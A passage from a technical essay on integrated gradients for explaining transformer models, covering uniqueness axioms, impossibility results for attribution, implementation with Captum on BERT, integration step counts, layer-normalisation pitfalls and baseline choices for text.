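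Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its actual value, no feature may have a negative score. The counterexample breaks this rule, because $x_1x_2$ never falls as $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise between 0 and 1. For functions with a continuous gradient, they add a linear function steep enough to make the whole function non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem, and then use linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. They found the same gap in two later uniqueness claims, one of them by Sundararajan and Amir Najmi in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), and repaired both with the same axiom.

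The second step also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that the symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal starting values and equal final values, so the path can curve in other cases. They construct a rule that follows the straight line when the axiom applies and a curve when it doesn't. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), the straight line gives each feature 0.25, while their curve gives about 0.23 and 0.27. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and still prefer straight lines for their simplicity, but simplicity is a weaker reason than uniqueness. They also tighten the conditions for completeness, requiring the function to have a bounded rate of change and to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

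*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) offers a more practical alternative, adapting the path to the network and proving that the path preserves symmetry. The method probably gives up linearity, because a sum of two networks would have its own path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the second gap with *affine scale invariance*, which requires scores to stay the same when one changes a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. One can then rescale every feature that differs between the baseline and the input so that it goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry requires the path between these rescaled points to be a straight line, and the path stays straight when one reverses the scaling. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance among those that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction.

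This result still assumes a single path, which excludes Shapley–Shubik by definition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other results don't need that assumption. Each singles out integrated gradients by adding a more particular requirement:

- *Proportionality*. If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the feature values. This works together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.
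- *Symmetric monotonicity*. If one function's slope in feature $i$ is nowhere greater than another function's slope in feature $j$, then feature $i$ must not score more per unit of change than feature $j$. This works together with linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, although networks with ReLUs need a further condition.
- *Shares by exponent*. In a product such as $x_1^{100}x_2$, each feature's share must be proportional to its exponent, and the scores for polynomial approximations of a function must converge to the scores for the function.

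For the product $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a zero baseline and both inputs equal to 2, the output is $2^{101}$. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of this output to $x_1$, whereas Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each feature.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for features of a model. The coordinates of a token embedding, for example, have no meaningful sum. Symmetric monotonicity seems more natural for a network, but it comes close to assuming the answer, since integrated gradients averages slopes to get exactly this kind of score per unit of change. The proofs are sound, but a reader who doubts the extra axiom has no reason to accept integrated gradients as the only right method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, because economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every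 desirable property.

### One score, opposite behaviours

Even an attribution with all of these properties may fail to answer the question a user has in mind. Take a single feature with baseline 0 and input 2, and three functions of it:

- $x/2$, which is rising at 2
- $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is flat at 2
- a function that equals $x$ up to 1.5 and $3-x$ after that, which is falling at 2

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness forces its score to be 1, so the score can't show whether increasing $x$ further would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. For the second function, the gradient of 0 is a poor measure of what $x$ has contributed since the baseline, but it correctly describes the effect of a small change in $x$ at the input.

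Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for all complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They need linearity only for models that are sums of one-feature functions, where each feature must get the same score it would get if its function were the whole model. They also assume that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range being considered. Finally, they assume that the class of possible models includes functions with the behaviours in question inside that range and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

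Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour while the feature receives that number as its score. If someone uses only the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as the feature increases, then in the worst case their probability of being right for rising models and their probability of being right for falling models add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. By contrast, the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

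Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. For functions of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they calculate that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, assuming a particular kind of baseline distribution. With $n=2$, the single baseline 0 and the input 1, the score is $a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 1, which happens about 15 percent of the time.

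Their experiments used ten networks for each of eight datasets, of which five were tables, three were small images and none was text. They tried to tell from a feature's score whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but were also close to guessing on images.

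People use attributions to predict the effect of small changes, though integrated gradients was arguably never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature. In their ten-pixel example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms, assuming a limit on how fast the output changes.

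The theorem applies to BERT only in part. People usually want to know what would happen without the word "Ireland", not what a tiny change in one coordinate of its embedding would do. If the baseline stands for a missing word, removing "Ireland" means moving its embedding all the way to the baseline, which the theorem does not cover. If "Ireland" were the only token that differed from the baseline, completeness would guarantee that its score equals the drop in output from removing it. Completeness does not guarantee this when several tokens differ from the baseline. For example, in the function $a+b-ab$ from the previous section, $a$ scored zero although removing it would have doubled the output.

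*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem on two grounds. First, it argues that failure on highly complex functions is unsurprising, whereas the paper's own theorem shows feature attribution failing on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Second, it objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer only negative results, while scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. The first point has some force, although $ax^2-x$ is not a complex function. The second overlooks their proposal to query the model directly.

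*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models differ in which feature matters more. ("Complete" must have another meaning here, since a ranking has no sum.) This result matters more for drawing conclusions that should hold after retraining than for explaining one fixed model.

### Is completeness worth having?

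*Interpretability*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using integrated gradients inside a network. It treats the activations in one layer as the features and an activation in a later layer as the output. It starts with the four axioms that all path methods satisfy and adds a fifth, consistency under a change of coordinates. If one rotates the axes so that the activation vector lies along the first axis, that axis must receive the entire attribution, because the vector has no component along the others.

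This requirement is there because a hidden layer often has no preferred axes, so a good method shouldn't depend on them. That argument is convincing for the residual stream and for token embeddings. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change a token's total integrated gradient, because that total is the dot product of the token's change with its average gradient. The argument is less convincing for MLP neurons, where the nonlinearity makes the individual coordinates special. Apollo Research also claims that only integrated gradients satisfies all five axioms. Since the proof starts from Friedman's theorem, it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found, and would need non-decreasing positivity or something similar to close it.

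One reader asked in the comments whether integrated gradients is simply slower than ablation. It is slower for a single connection, because ablation takes one forward pass and integrated gradients takes one gradient per step. The reply was that measuring how every connection between two layers of width $d$ affects the final loss takes about $d^2$ ablations, but only $d$ times the number of steps with integrated gradients. At BERT's width of 768 and with 50 steps, that is about 590,000 ablations compared with 38,400 gradients. Measuring only the effect on the next layer's activations takes 768 ablations, because each one shows the change in all of those activations at once.

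The sharper disagreement was about completeness. One commenter, who professed little confidence, saw no need for the property and doubted that any sensible method could have it. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, which counts as much in the average as the gradient at the actual input. Someone who appears to be one of the post's authors replied, also without much confidence, that scores without such a normalisation can hardly be called attributions. The post's method loses completeness when it combines many texts, because it takes the root mean square of the scores so that positive and negative values don't cancel.

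Completeness also has drawbacks. Sundararajan and Najmi call attributions "a kind of forced linearization", because they express a function with interactions as a sum of separate parts. Bilodeau and colleagues recount a proof by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that no complete method for piecewise linear models can depend only on the model's local weights. For example, the flat function above has the same slope near 2 as a function that is constant everywhere, yet a complete method must give the flat function a score of 1 and the constant function a score of 0.

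Whether to use a complete method depends on what the scores are for. In the earlier example where BERT needs both "capital" and "Ireland" to predict "Dublin", the ablation scores of nearly 0.9 correctly predict the effect of removing either word. A complete method has to divide the 0.9 between the words, perhaps into 0.45 each. Those scores can serve as shares of the prediction, but they don't measure the effect of removing a word.

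## Running integrated gradients on a BERT classifier

Applying the formula to text requires choosing which output to explain, what to put in place of the words, and at which layer the path should run. For example, PyPI's *transformers interpret*, the page of a Python package for explaining transformers, gives scores for the sentence "I love you, I like you". The model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative text. Its tokenizer splits the sentence into seven tokens and adds the classification marker and the separator. Each of the nine has an embedding of 768 numbers, so there are 6,912 features to score.

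### From a sentence to token scores

The first choice is the target, the output to be attributed to the input tokens. Suppose a review's logits are 3 for "positive" and −3 for "negative", and both are 0 on the baseline. The scores then add up to 3 if the target is the positive logit, 6 if it is the difference between the logits, and about 0.5 if it is the probability of "positive", which rises from 0.5 to 0.998. Potts (2022), in a notebook for a Stanford course, uses the logit of the true label. His classifier is a RoBERTa model, which has BERT's design but was trained differently.

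The target should be the same output along the whole path. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* applies integrated gradients to a BERT model that answers questions by picking the first and last token of the answer in a passage. At each point of the path, the code takes the largest "start" logit, whichever token has it. If the token chosen on the real input doesn't have the largest logit near the baseline, the scores don't add up to the change in that token's logit. It is safer to pick the token once, on the real input, and use its logit as the target at every point.

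The next step is to choose a baseline, which must be as long as the input. Captum and Potts both keep the classification marker and the separators, and replace every other token with the padding token. This token normally fills up short texts when a model processes several at once. Other baselines can give quite different scores.

The path runs between the tokens' embeddings because it can't run through the tokens themselves. A token enters BERT as a row number in the embedding table, and these numbers are only labels, so the output has no gradient with respect to them. If "love" were row 2,000 and padding row 0, the point halfway would be row 1,000, which belongs to some unrelated token, and most other points would fall between two rows.

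The whole calculation is short:

```
ids      = tokenize(sentence)
base_ids = ids, with every ordinary token replaced by padding
x, x0    = embed(ids), embed(base_ids)       # 768 numbers per token
total    = 0
for k = 1 to m:
    z      = x0 + (k - 0.5)/m * (x - x0)     # a point on the path
    total += gradient of logit(z) at z
scores   = row sums of (x - x0) * total / m  # one number per token
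gap      = sum(scores) - (logit(x) - logit(x0))
```

`embed` is the embedding layer, and `logit` runs the rest of the network and returns the target. The last line checks completeness.

Small coding errors are easy to make. A short illustrative function in a notebook by Potts misplaces a bracket and computes $(x'+\alpha)(x-x')$ instead of $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. The two are equal for the zero baseline in his example, but halfway from a baseline of 1 to an input of 3, the function returns 3 instead of 2. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, must also be off. The RoBERTa code in the same notebook puts the model back into training mode after each prediction, so the scores for every sentence after the first seem to contain some random noise.

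Ranking tokens by the length of each row instead of its sum discards the sign and can rank a token highly even when its total contribution is zero. In an invented example with two coordinates per token, "love" has scores of 0.5 and −0.1, and "hate" has scores of −0.5 and 0.1. The sums are 0.4 and −0.4, but both lengths are 0.51. A third token with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would have a sum of zero but rank first, with a length of 0.71. Using sums also lets you add the scores of a split word's pieces to get a score for the whole word.

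### Before or after the normalisation

BERT's embedding layer adds the word, position and segment (sentence) vectors and then normalises the sum, according to a comment in the source code of Botiverse, which includes a version of BERT. A path can therefore start from the word vectors, the sum or the normalised result, and this choice can determine whether the calculation works at all.

Take one token, and let $s$ be the sum of its three vectors. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the 768 coordinates of $s$ and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The normalisation is

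$$\text{LN}(s)=\gamma\odot\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AllenNLP's *transformer embeddings*, the documentation of a language-processing library, gives its default as $10^{-12}$.

Now suppose someone takes zero as the baseline for the whole sum. The points on the path are $\alpha s$, with mean $\alpha\mu$ and variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2$, so

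$$\text{LN}(\alpha s)=\gamma\odot\frac{\alpha(s-\mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta=\gamma\odot\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon/\alpha^2}}+\beta.$$

Without $\varepsilon$, the $\alpha$ would cancel, and the network would give the same output everywhere on the path except at zero itself. With $\varepsilon$, the first term has the fraction

$$r(\alpha)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon/(\alpha^2\sigma^2)}}$$

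of its full size. The table shows this fraction for $\sigma=0.05$, a value chosen for illustration.

| Position on the path, $\alpha$ | Fraction of full size, $r(\alpha)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.447 |
| 0.0001 | 0.981 |
| 0.0006 | 0.9994 |
| 0.02 | 0.9999995 |
| 1 | 1 |

Almost all of the change happens in the first ten-thousandth of the path. With 50 equal steps and right endpoints, the first gradient is taken at $\alpha=0.02$, well past this change. If the output rose in proportion to $r$, the 50 steps would recover about a millionth of the rise. Gauss–Legendre points are denser near the ends of the path, but the first of 50 is still at about 0.0006, and they would recover only about 0.3 percent of the rise.

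The completeness check reveals the failure, because the token scores add up to almost nothing even though the output has changed. Away from zero, stretching a token's vector has no effect on the output, but changing its direction does. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the vector rather than zero, so the token's 768 scores cancel when summed even though they are not small individually. Row lengths do not show this cancellation, so a map of them can look plausible even when the calculation has missed nearly the whole integral.

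The exact integral would be fine, since the scores don't depend on how fast one travels along a path. If the tokens have similar values of $\sigma$, it would give about the same token scores as a straight line from $\beta$ after the normalisation. The simplest remedy is to interpolate after the normalisation, as Captum does in the first part of its tutorial. Another is to interpolate only the word vectors and keep the position and segment vectors fixed, so that the sum doesn't shrink to zero. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a guide to the explanation library Alibi, does this by integrating over the word embedding layer. The normalisation then bends the straight line into a curve, so the scores generally differ from those of a straight path after the normalisation. A padding baseline also avoids the problem at zero, because the padding token has a nonzero vector.

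One can also score the word, position and segment vectors separately. The layer adds them, so all three have the same gradient at every point. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the path, the score of the word vector $w$ is $(w-w')\cdot\bar g$, and the other two have scores of the same form. The three scores add up to the score of the unnormalised sum, but not to the score after normalisation, where the path is different.

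This partly answers a question from a GitHub thread reproduced in Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer*. A user of the Captum tutorial found a score of 0.3861 for "what" with the whole embedding layer, but 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07 for its three parts, which add up to 0.08. If the user kept the tutorial's code, the mismatch has two other causes. The code divides each set of scores by that set's own norm, so the numbers are on different scales. It also uses a different baseline for the three parts, with every token at position 0 and in the first segment.

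Potts also lists the output of the first transformer block as a place to run the path. Attention has already mixed the tokens by that point, so each score belongs to a position in the text rather than to a single word.

### The software

Captum does this with the class LayerIntegratedGradients, which uses a hook, a function that PyTorch runs when a layer finishes and that can replace the layer's output. According to Captum's source code, the class first records the layer's output for the real tokens and for the baseline tokens, then computes points between the two. For each point, it runs the model on the real tokens again, and the hook replaces their embeddings with the interpolated ones. The class then averages the gradients with respect to these inserted vectors. It works on any layer, so it is also useful for hidden neurons.

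The completeness check can fail if the input and baseline use different attention masks. BERT's attention mask marks which positions to ignore, usually padding. Captum avoids the problem by making every position visible for both the input and the baseline. If a user instead passes a separate mask that hides the baseline's padding, the class runs the whole path with the input's mask but computes the baseline output for the check with the baseline's mask. The model's output at the baseline can differ between the two masks, and adding steps won't remove that gap. If the gap settles at a fixed value as steps increase, a mask mismatch may be the cause.

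The package transformers-interpret wraps Captum, so running integrated gradients takes only a few lines of code. Troxler and Schelldorfer (2023), in *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers*, used it on a DistilBERT classifier they had trained to recognise bodily injury in reports of car accidents. They looked at the word scores for every report it had misclassified, and they recommend such scores for finding ambiguous statements and wrong labels. But the scores can't explain errors caused by text the model never read. The model reads at most 512 tokens, so any sentence after that has no embedding and hence no score, and the reports in which it missed an injury averaged more than 500 words. Splitting long reports into chunks raised the accuracy from 90.4 to 92.8 percent.

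For generated text, Bau Lab recommends Inseq, a library that supports GPT-2, Llama and several translation models. Inseq attributes each output token separately, repeating the calculation with that token as the target and the tokens generated so far as part of the input. Captum has also had tools for generated text since version 0.7, and its *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods to a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

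### How many steps BERT needs

The step counts that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended came from older kinds of network. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured how many steps are needed for the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They took 100 random texts from each of three datasets, two of news articles and one of film reviews. For each text, they looked for the smallest number of steps that reduced the gap in the completeness check to 5 percent of the true difference or less.

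Of the 1,200 combinations of model and text, 1,186 reached this target within 1,000 steps, including all 300 for BERT-base. The worst result was for RoBERTa-base on film reviews, where 5 of 100 texts did not reach it. For BERT-large on one of the news datasets, about 60 of the 100 texts needed no more than 100 steps. But a few had errors above 100 percent with more than 1,000 steps, and at least one had an error above 700 percent with 5,000 steps.

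These figures overstate the method's accuracy in some cases and understate it in others. Makino and colleagues counted the first time the error fell below 5 percent, but it can rise again with more steps. For one text, the error swung sharply as the number of steps grew, and was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, so some texts may have met the target by chance. The percentage error also becomes very large when the outputs on the input and the baseline are nearly equal. A gap of 0.07 on a difference of 0.01 is an error of 700 percent, though it may hardly matter in practice.

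Makino and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the gradient. For many texts, the gradient is close to zero on most of the path and large on a short stretch, which a coarse set of points can miss. The normalisation would produce such a stretch close to $\alpha=0$, but they found it in different places for different texts and don't connect it with the normalisation. With too few steps, the error was concentrated in a few tokens, which wrongly looked important because they got large scores that vanished once there were enough steps.

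They also found that a plain Riemann sum was consistently more accurate than Gauss–Legendre, Captum's default. This is plausible, because the advantage of Gauss–Legendre depends on the function being smooth. However, their printed formula for Gauss–Legendre wrongly puts the weights inside the gradient's argument. This may be only a misprint, but the comparison is worth repeating before changing the default.

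Makino and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles, which is safer than stopping at the first good value. Running 64, 128, 256 and then 512 steps takes 960 steps in total, less than twice as many as the last run alone.

Captum runs a forward and backward pass at each step, plus two forward passes to record the embeddings and two for the check, so 50 steps take up to 54 forward and 50 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 150 forward passes. Ablating the seven ordinary tokens of "I love you, I like you" one at a time takes eight forward passes, including one on the full sentence. Integrated gradients takes less computation than ablation only for texts of more than about 150 tokens. Explaining a generated answer of 100 tokens, with 50 steps for each token,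 takes about 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

### Reading published scores

For "I love you, I like you", PyPI lists these scores for the first few tokens:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| classification marker | 0 |
| i | 0.278 |
| love | 0.779 |
| you | 0.386 |
| comma | −0.02 |

The marker's score is exactly zero because the marker is also in the baseline, even though the classifier's prediction is computed from that position. "Love" has twice the score of "you", as one might expect of a sentiment classifier. The comma's score is negative, but so small that it could easily come from error in approximating the integral.

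The 0.779 is not a share of a logit or a probability. The package appears to rescale its scores as the Captum tutorial does, dividing them by their L2 norm so that their squares add up to 1. This preserves signs and ranks but removes the units, so the completeness check only works before rescaling. Potts also subtracts the mean score from every token's score. If the mean is 0.2, a token that scored 0.1 ends up at -0.1, and the markers, which contributed nothing, end up at -0.2.

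In Captum's example, the question is "What is important to us?" and the passage is "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The model correctly answers "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds". The tokenizer splits "empower" into "em" and "##power", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word.

For the start of the answer, the five highest word-vector scores are 0.41 for "it", 0.40 for the comma, 0.35 for "important" in the question, 0.29 for the "to" that begins the answer, and 0.23 for "us" in the question. Their squares add up to about 0.59 out of a total of 1, so the other tokens account for the remaining 0.41. Some of those tokens may have strongly negative scores, which a list of the highest scores omits.

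Neither piece of "empower" is on this list, but "##power" leads the list for position vectors, with 0.50. The baseline for position vectors puts every token at position 0, so this score measures the effect of moving "##power" to its actual place in the text and does not reflect the meaning of "power". The score for the whole word is the sum of the scores for "em" and "##power". Because "em" is not in the top five, its score is at most 0.22, the lowest value listed, and the total for "empower" is at most 0.72. If "em" has a negative score, the total is below 0.50.

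## Choosing a baseline and a path for text

Changing the baseline changes the scores, and the completeness check can't show which baseline is better, because completeness holds for all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues give two criteria. The output at the baseline should be close to zero, so that the scores account for the output itself, and the baseline should contain no signal. The second criterion is needed because an input can meet the first and still contain signal. For example, a tiny change to a photograph of a microscope can bring a classifier's score for "elephant" to zero, but with that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

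A black image meets both criteria fairly well and is also a valid input. Text has no equivalent input. Every word has some meaning or grammatical role, and deleting words shortens the text and shifts the positions of the words that follow. Even for an empty review, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" must add up to one, so they can't both be zero.

A black baseline is not neutral, even for images. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that black pixels always score zero with this baseline, including those in the black parts of a killer whale. Similarly, in a medical model with a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero would score zero even though it would be fatal.

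For text, the choice of baseline determines what the scores explain:

| Baseline for the words | What the scores explain |
|---|---|
| Zero vector | How the output changes as the embeddings grow from nothing to their actual values |
| Padding token | How the output differs from that for a row of padding |
| Mask token | How the output differs from that for a sentence with every word hidden |
| Average embedding | How the output differs from that for words at the centre of the vocabulary |
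| Sampled texts | How the output differs from the average output for those texts |
| Minimally changed sentence | How the output differs from that for one particular alternative |

### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. In the limit, a word with no importance would have an embedding of length zero. They acknowledge that a zero vector is not a valid text input. In their translation experiment, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Neither of their text models was a transformer; they used an LSTM for translation and a convolutional network for classifying questions.

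Their argument is weaker for BERT, where the normalisation in the embedding layer lets a short vector affect the output as much as a long one. The argument still partly holds if the word vector alone shrinks, because the position vector then makes up more of the sum.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem in large language models. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient highlights the word "Columbia" earlier in the prompt. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives much larger scores to the first few tokens, which obscures "Columbia".

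They traced this to the part of the path near the baseline. At about $\alpha=0.01$, the gradients were largest for the first tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. The gradients were also large there overall, so this short stretch dominated the sum. Further along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and".

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near the baseline to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that receive a large share of many heads' attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In a decoder, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. When all the embeddings are close to zero, content has almost no effect on attention, and position can dominate.

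There may be a second cause. LLaMA normalises the vectors before they enter the first attention layer, so near the baseline the output depends mostly on the direction of each embedding and hardly on its length. If a function $g$ depends only on direction, then

$$\nabla g(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla g(x),$$

and the gradient at $\alpha=0.05$ is 20 times as long as at $\alpha=1$. As with BERT's normalisation, these large gradients cancel in a token's signed sum but not in the length of its score vector, which Liu and colleagues used. Signed sums might therefore show less distortion.

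They also compared methods by replacing the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. On story passages with LLaMA-3.2 3B, integrated gradients scored 0.69 on their summary measure of the fall, lower than the 1.12 for gradient times input. The two methods tied for Qwen2.5 3B. For Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients had the best score of any method, 1.34, and the runner-up had 1.20.

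That last result depended on how they removed the tokens. When they used padding tokens instead of zeros, integrated gradients scored 0.42 on the same model and task, and the other methods scored between 0.42 and 0.48. It still fell short on LLaMA-3.2 3B, scoring 0.77 against 1.32. These tests used only 20 steps along the path, fewer than many texts needed in Makino and colleagues' experiments, so numerical error may explain some of the shortfall. The results are still a good reason to avoid an all-zero baseline in a decoder unless another baseline gives similar scores.

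### Padding and mask tokens

The attention mask normally hides padding tokens, so the model never learns to interpret them. A baseline of visible padding therefore gives the model unfamiliar input, even though padding seems a natural choice because it carries no meaning for the reader. In the Qwen2.5 models, the padding token also marks the end of a text, so this baseline is a row of end-of-text markers.

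BERT learned to use its mask token during pretraining, so a mask is a better substitute for a single word than padding is. Masks are less suitable for replacing every word in a sentence, because pretraining replaced only about 12 percent of tokens with them, and fine-tuning on ordinary reviews may not have included any.

A mask also signals to BERT that a word belongs in that position. In "The __ of Ireland is Dublin", the model can often infer "capital" from the other words. The score for "capital" then measures what the word adds to that inference, which may be very little.

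The mask baseline has a stronger justification in a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. For each block of text, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 and masked each token with that probability. The training data therefore ranged from complete text to blocks with almost every token masked, so an all-mask baseline is close to inputs the model was trained on.

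Madsen and colleagues also say that they trained the model on the states along the path from the mask to the actual token. This seems true only of the two endpoints, because training either masks a token or leaves it unchanged, and never produces an embedding between the two.

For other models, they point to earlier work that introduced masking during fine-tuning. Randomly masking words while training a BERT classifier would teach it to handle missing words and is probably the simplest way to make the mask a meaningful baseline.

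### Averages, samples and counterfactuals

An average embedding is the mean of all the vectors in the embedding table. It may not be close to any real word's embedding. A plain mean also counts a rare word piece as much as "the", but weighting by frequency would fix that.

The output for an average input generally differs from the average output. Suppose $F(x)=x^2$, where the feature $x$ is −1 in half of all texts and 1 in the other half. The average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the average output is 1. A score measured from the average embedding therefore doesn't explain how a text differs from a typical one.

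Expected gradients answers that question directly by drawing whole texts as baselines. If $D$ is the collection from which the baselines $x'$ come, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

In practice, we repeatedly draw a text from $D$ and a random point on the line from that text to the input, compute the expression in brackets, and average the results. The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. For $x^2$ at an input of 2, expected gradients gives $4-1=3$, while the average baseline gives 4.

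Sampling baselines also makes the method less likely to miss particular values, because a word that matches one baseline will differ from most of the others. Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the output. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The researchers didn't name a best baseline, partly because the methods need different numbers of samples to become accurate.

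Texts are harder to sample as baselines than images of a fixed size. They differ in length, so one has to cut or pad them, and the fifth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another. "Terrible" may be compared with "the" or with "wonderful", depending on chance. The scores also depend on which texts are in $D$. If $D$ contains only positive reviews, ordinary praise may score close to zero because the baselines contain it too.

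Expected gradients also needs more computation. For a linear function, integrated gradients is exact after one step, but expected gradients still has an error from choosing baselines at random. Halving that error takes four times as many samples, whereas halving the error of an ordinary Riemann sum usually takes only twice as many steps. This helps explain why Achara and colleagues found a much larger gap in the completeness check with expected gradients than with a single matched baseline.

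For a narrower question, the baseline can be a minimally changed sentence. To explain why BERT completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" instead of "Paris", we can use "The capital of France is" as the baseline and the "Dublin" logit minus the "Paris" logit as the target. If "Ireland" and "France" are single tokens, only that token changes. By completeness, its attribution equals the whole change in the target between the two sentences, which takes two forward passes and no integration to compute.

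Integrated gradients becomes useful when several tokens change. With "The currency of France is" as the baseline, it divides the difference in the model's output between "capital" and "Ireland". Words that the two sentences share score zero, so "capital" scores zero when both sentences contain it, even if BERT needs it. The scores also depend on the alternative one chooses, and the two sentences must split into the same number of tokens. But when the question is about one specific alternative, this baseline is the easiest to interpret, and both ends of the path are real sentences.

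### Baselines inside BERT's layers

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) studied which baseline choices matter when integrated gradients is applied to a single layer. For each layer of BERT-base, they measured how much each token's input vector contributed to each token's output vector. They used the distance between the output vector and its value at the baseline as the target.

They calculated these contributions in two ways. One method treated the layer as a whole, while the other scored the attention heads and the rest of the layer separately, multiplied the results and summed the products over the heads. They then measured the gap between the two sets on 1,700 sentences.

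One of their baselines starts every token at the vector of the output token under study. The scores then measure what the other tokens add compared with a sentence made of copies of that token. When both calculations used this baseline for attention, the gap was 0.214, the smallest they report. They warn against comparing whole-layer gaps across baselines, since the baseline also affects the scale.

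The baseline for the second part of the layer hardly mattered. Replacing zeros with the values that attention produced at its own baseline changed the gap by at most about 0.001. Among the best combinations Suzuki and colleagues list, changing the attention baseline or the treatment of a token's own score changed the gap by 0.007 to 0.025. A token's own score is zero by construction when the token serves as its own baseline, so they estimated it from a zero baseline or from the attention weights.

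These results suggest checking the attention baseline first. They don't show which baseline is faithful, because both calculations use integrated gradients and could agree while both were wrong. The second baseline also applies to the attention heads' outputs. Neuron activations raise separate questions about baselines.

### Paths that stay near real words

Even with a good baseline, the points between it and the input don't match the embedding of any word. At the halfway point between the mask and "Ireland", BERT receives the average of their two vectors. All the other words are averaged with the mask too, so the whole sentence is unlike anything in the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues raise the same concern about partly faded images.

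Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren (2021) proposed a different path in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. It starts at the actual word and moves towards the baseline, staying close to other words on the way:

1. List each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space.
2. From the current word, choose one of its neighbours as an anchor.
3. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current point and the baseline. Replace any other coordinate with a value a small step from the current point towards the baseline.
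4. Make the result the next point on the path, and continue the search from the anchor.

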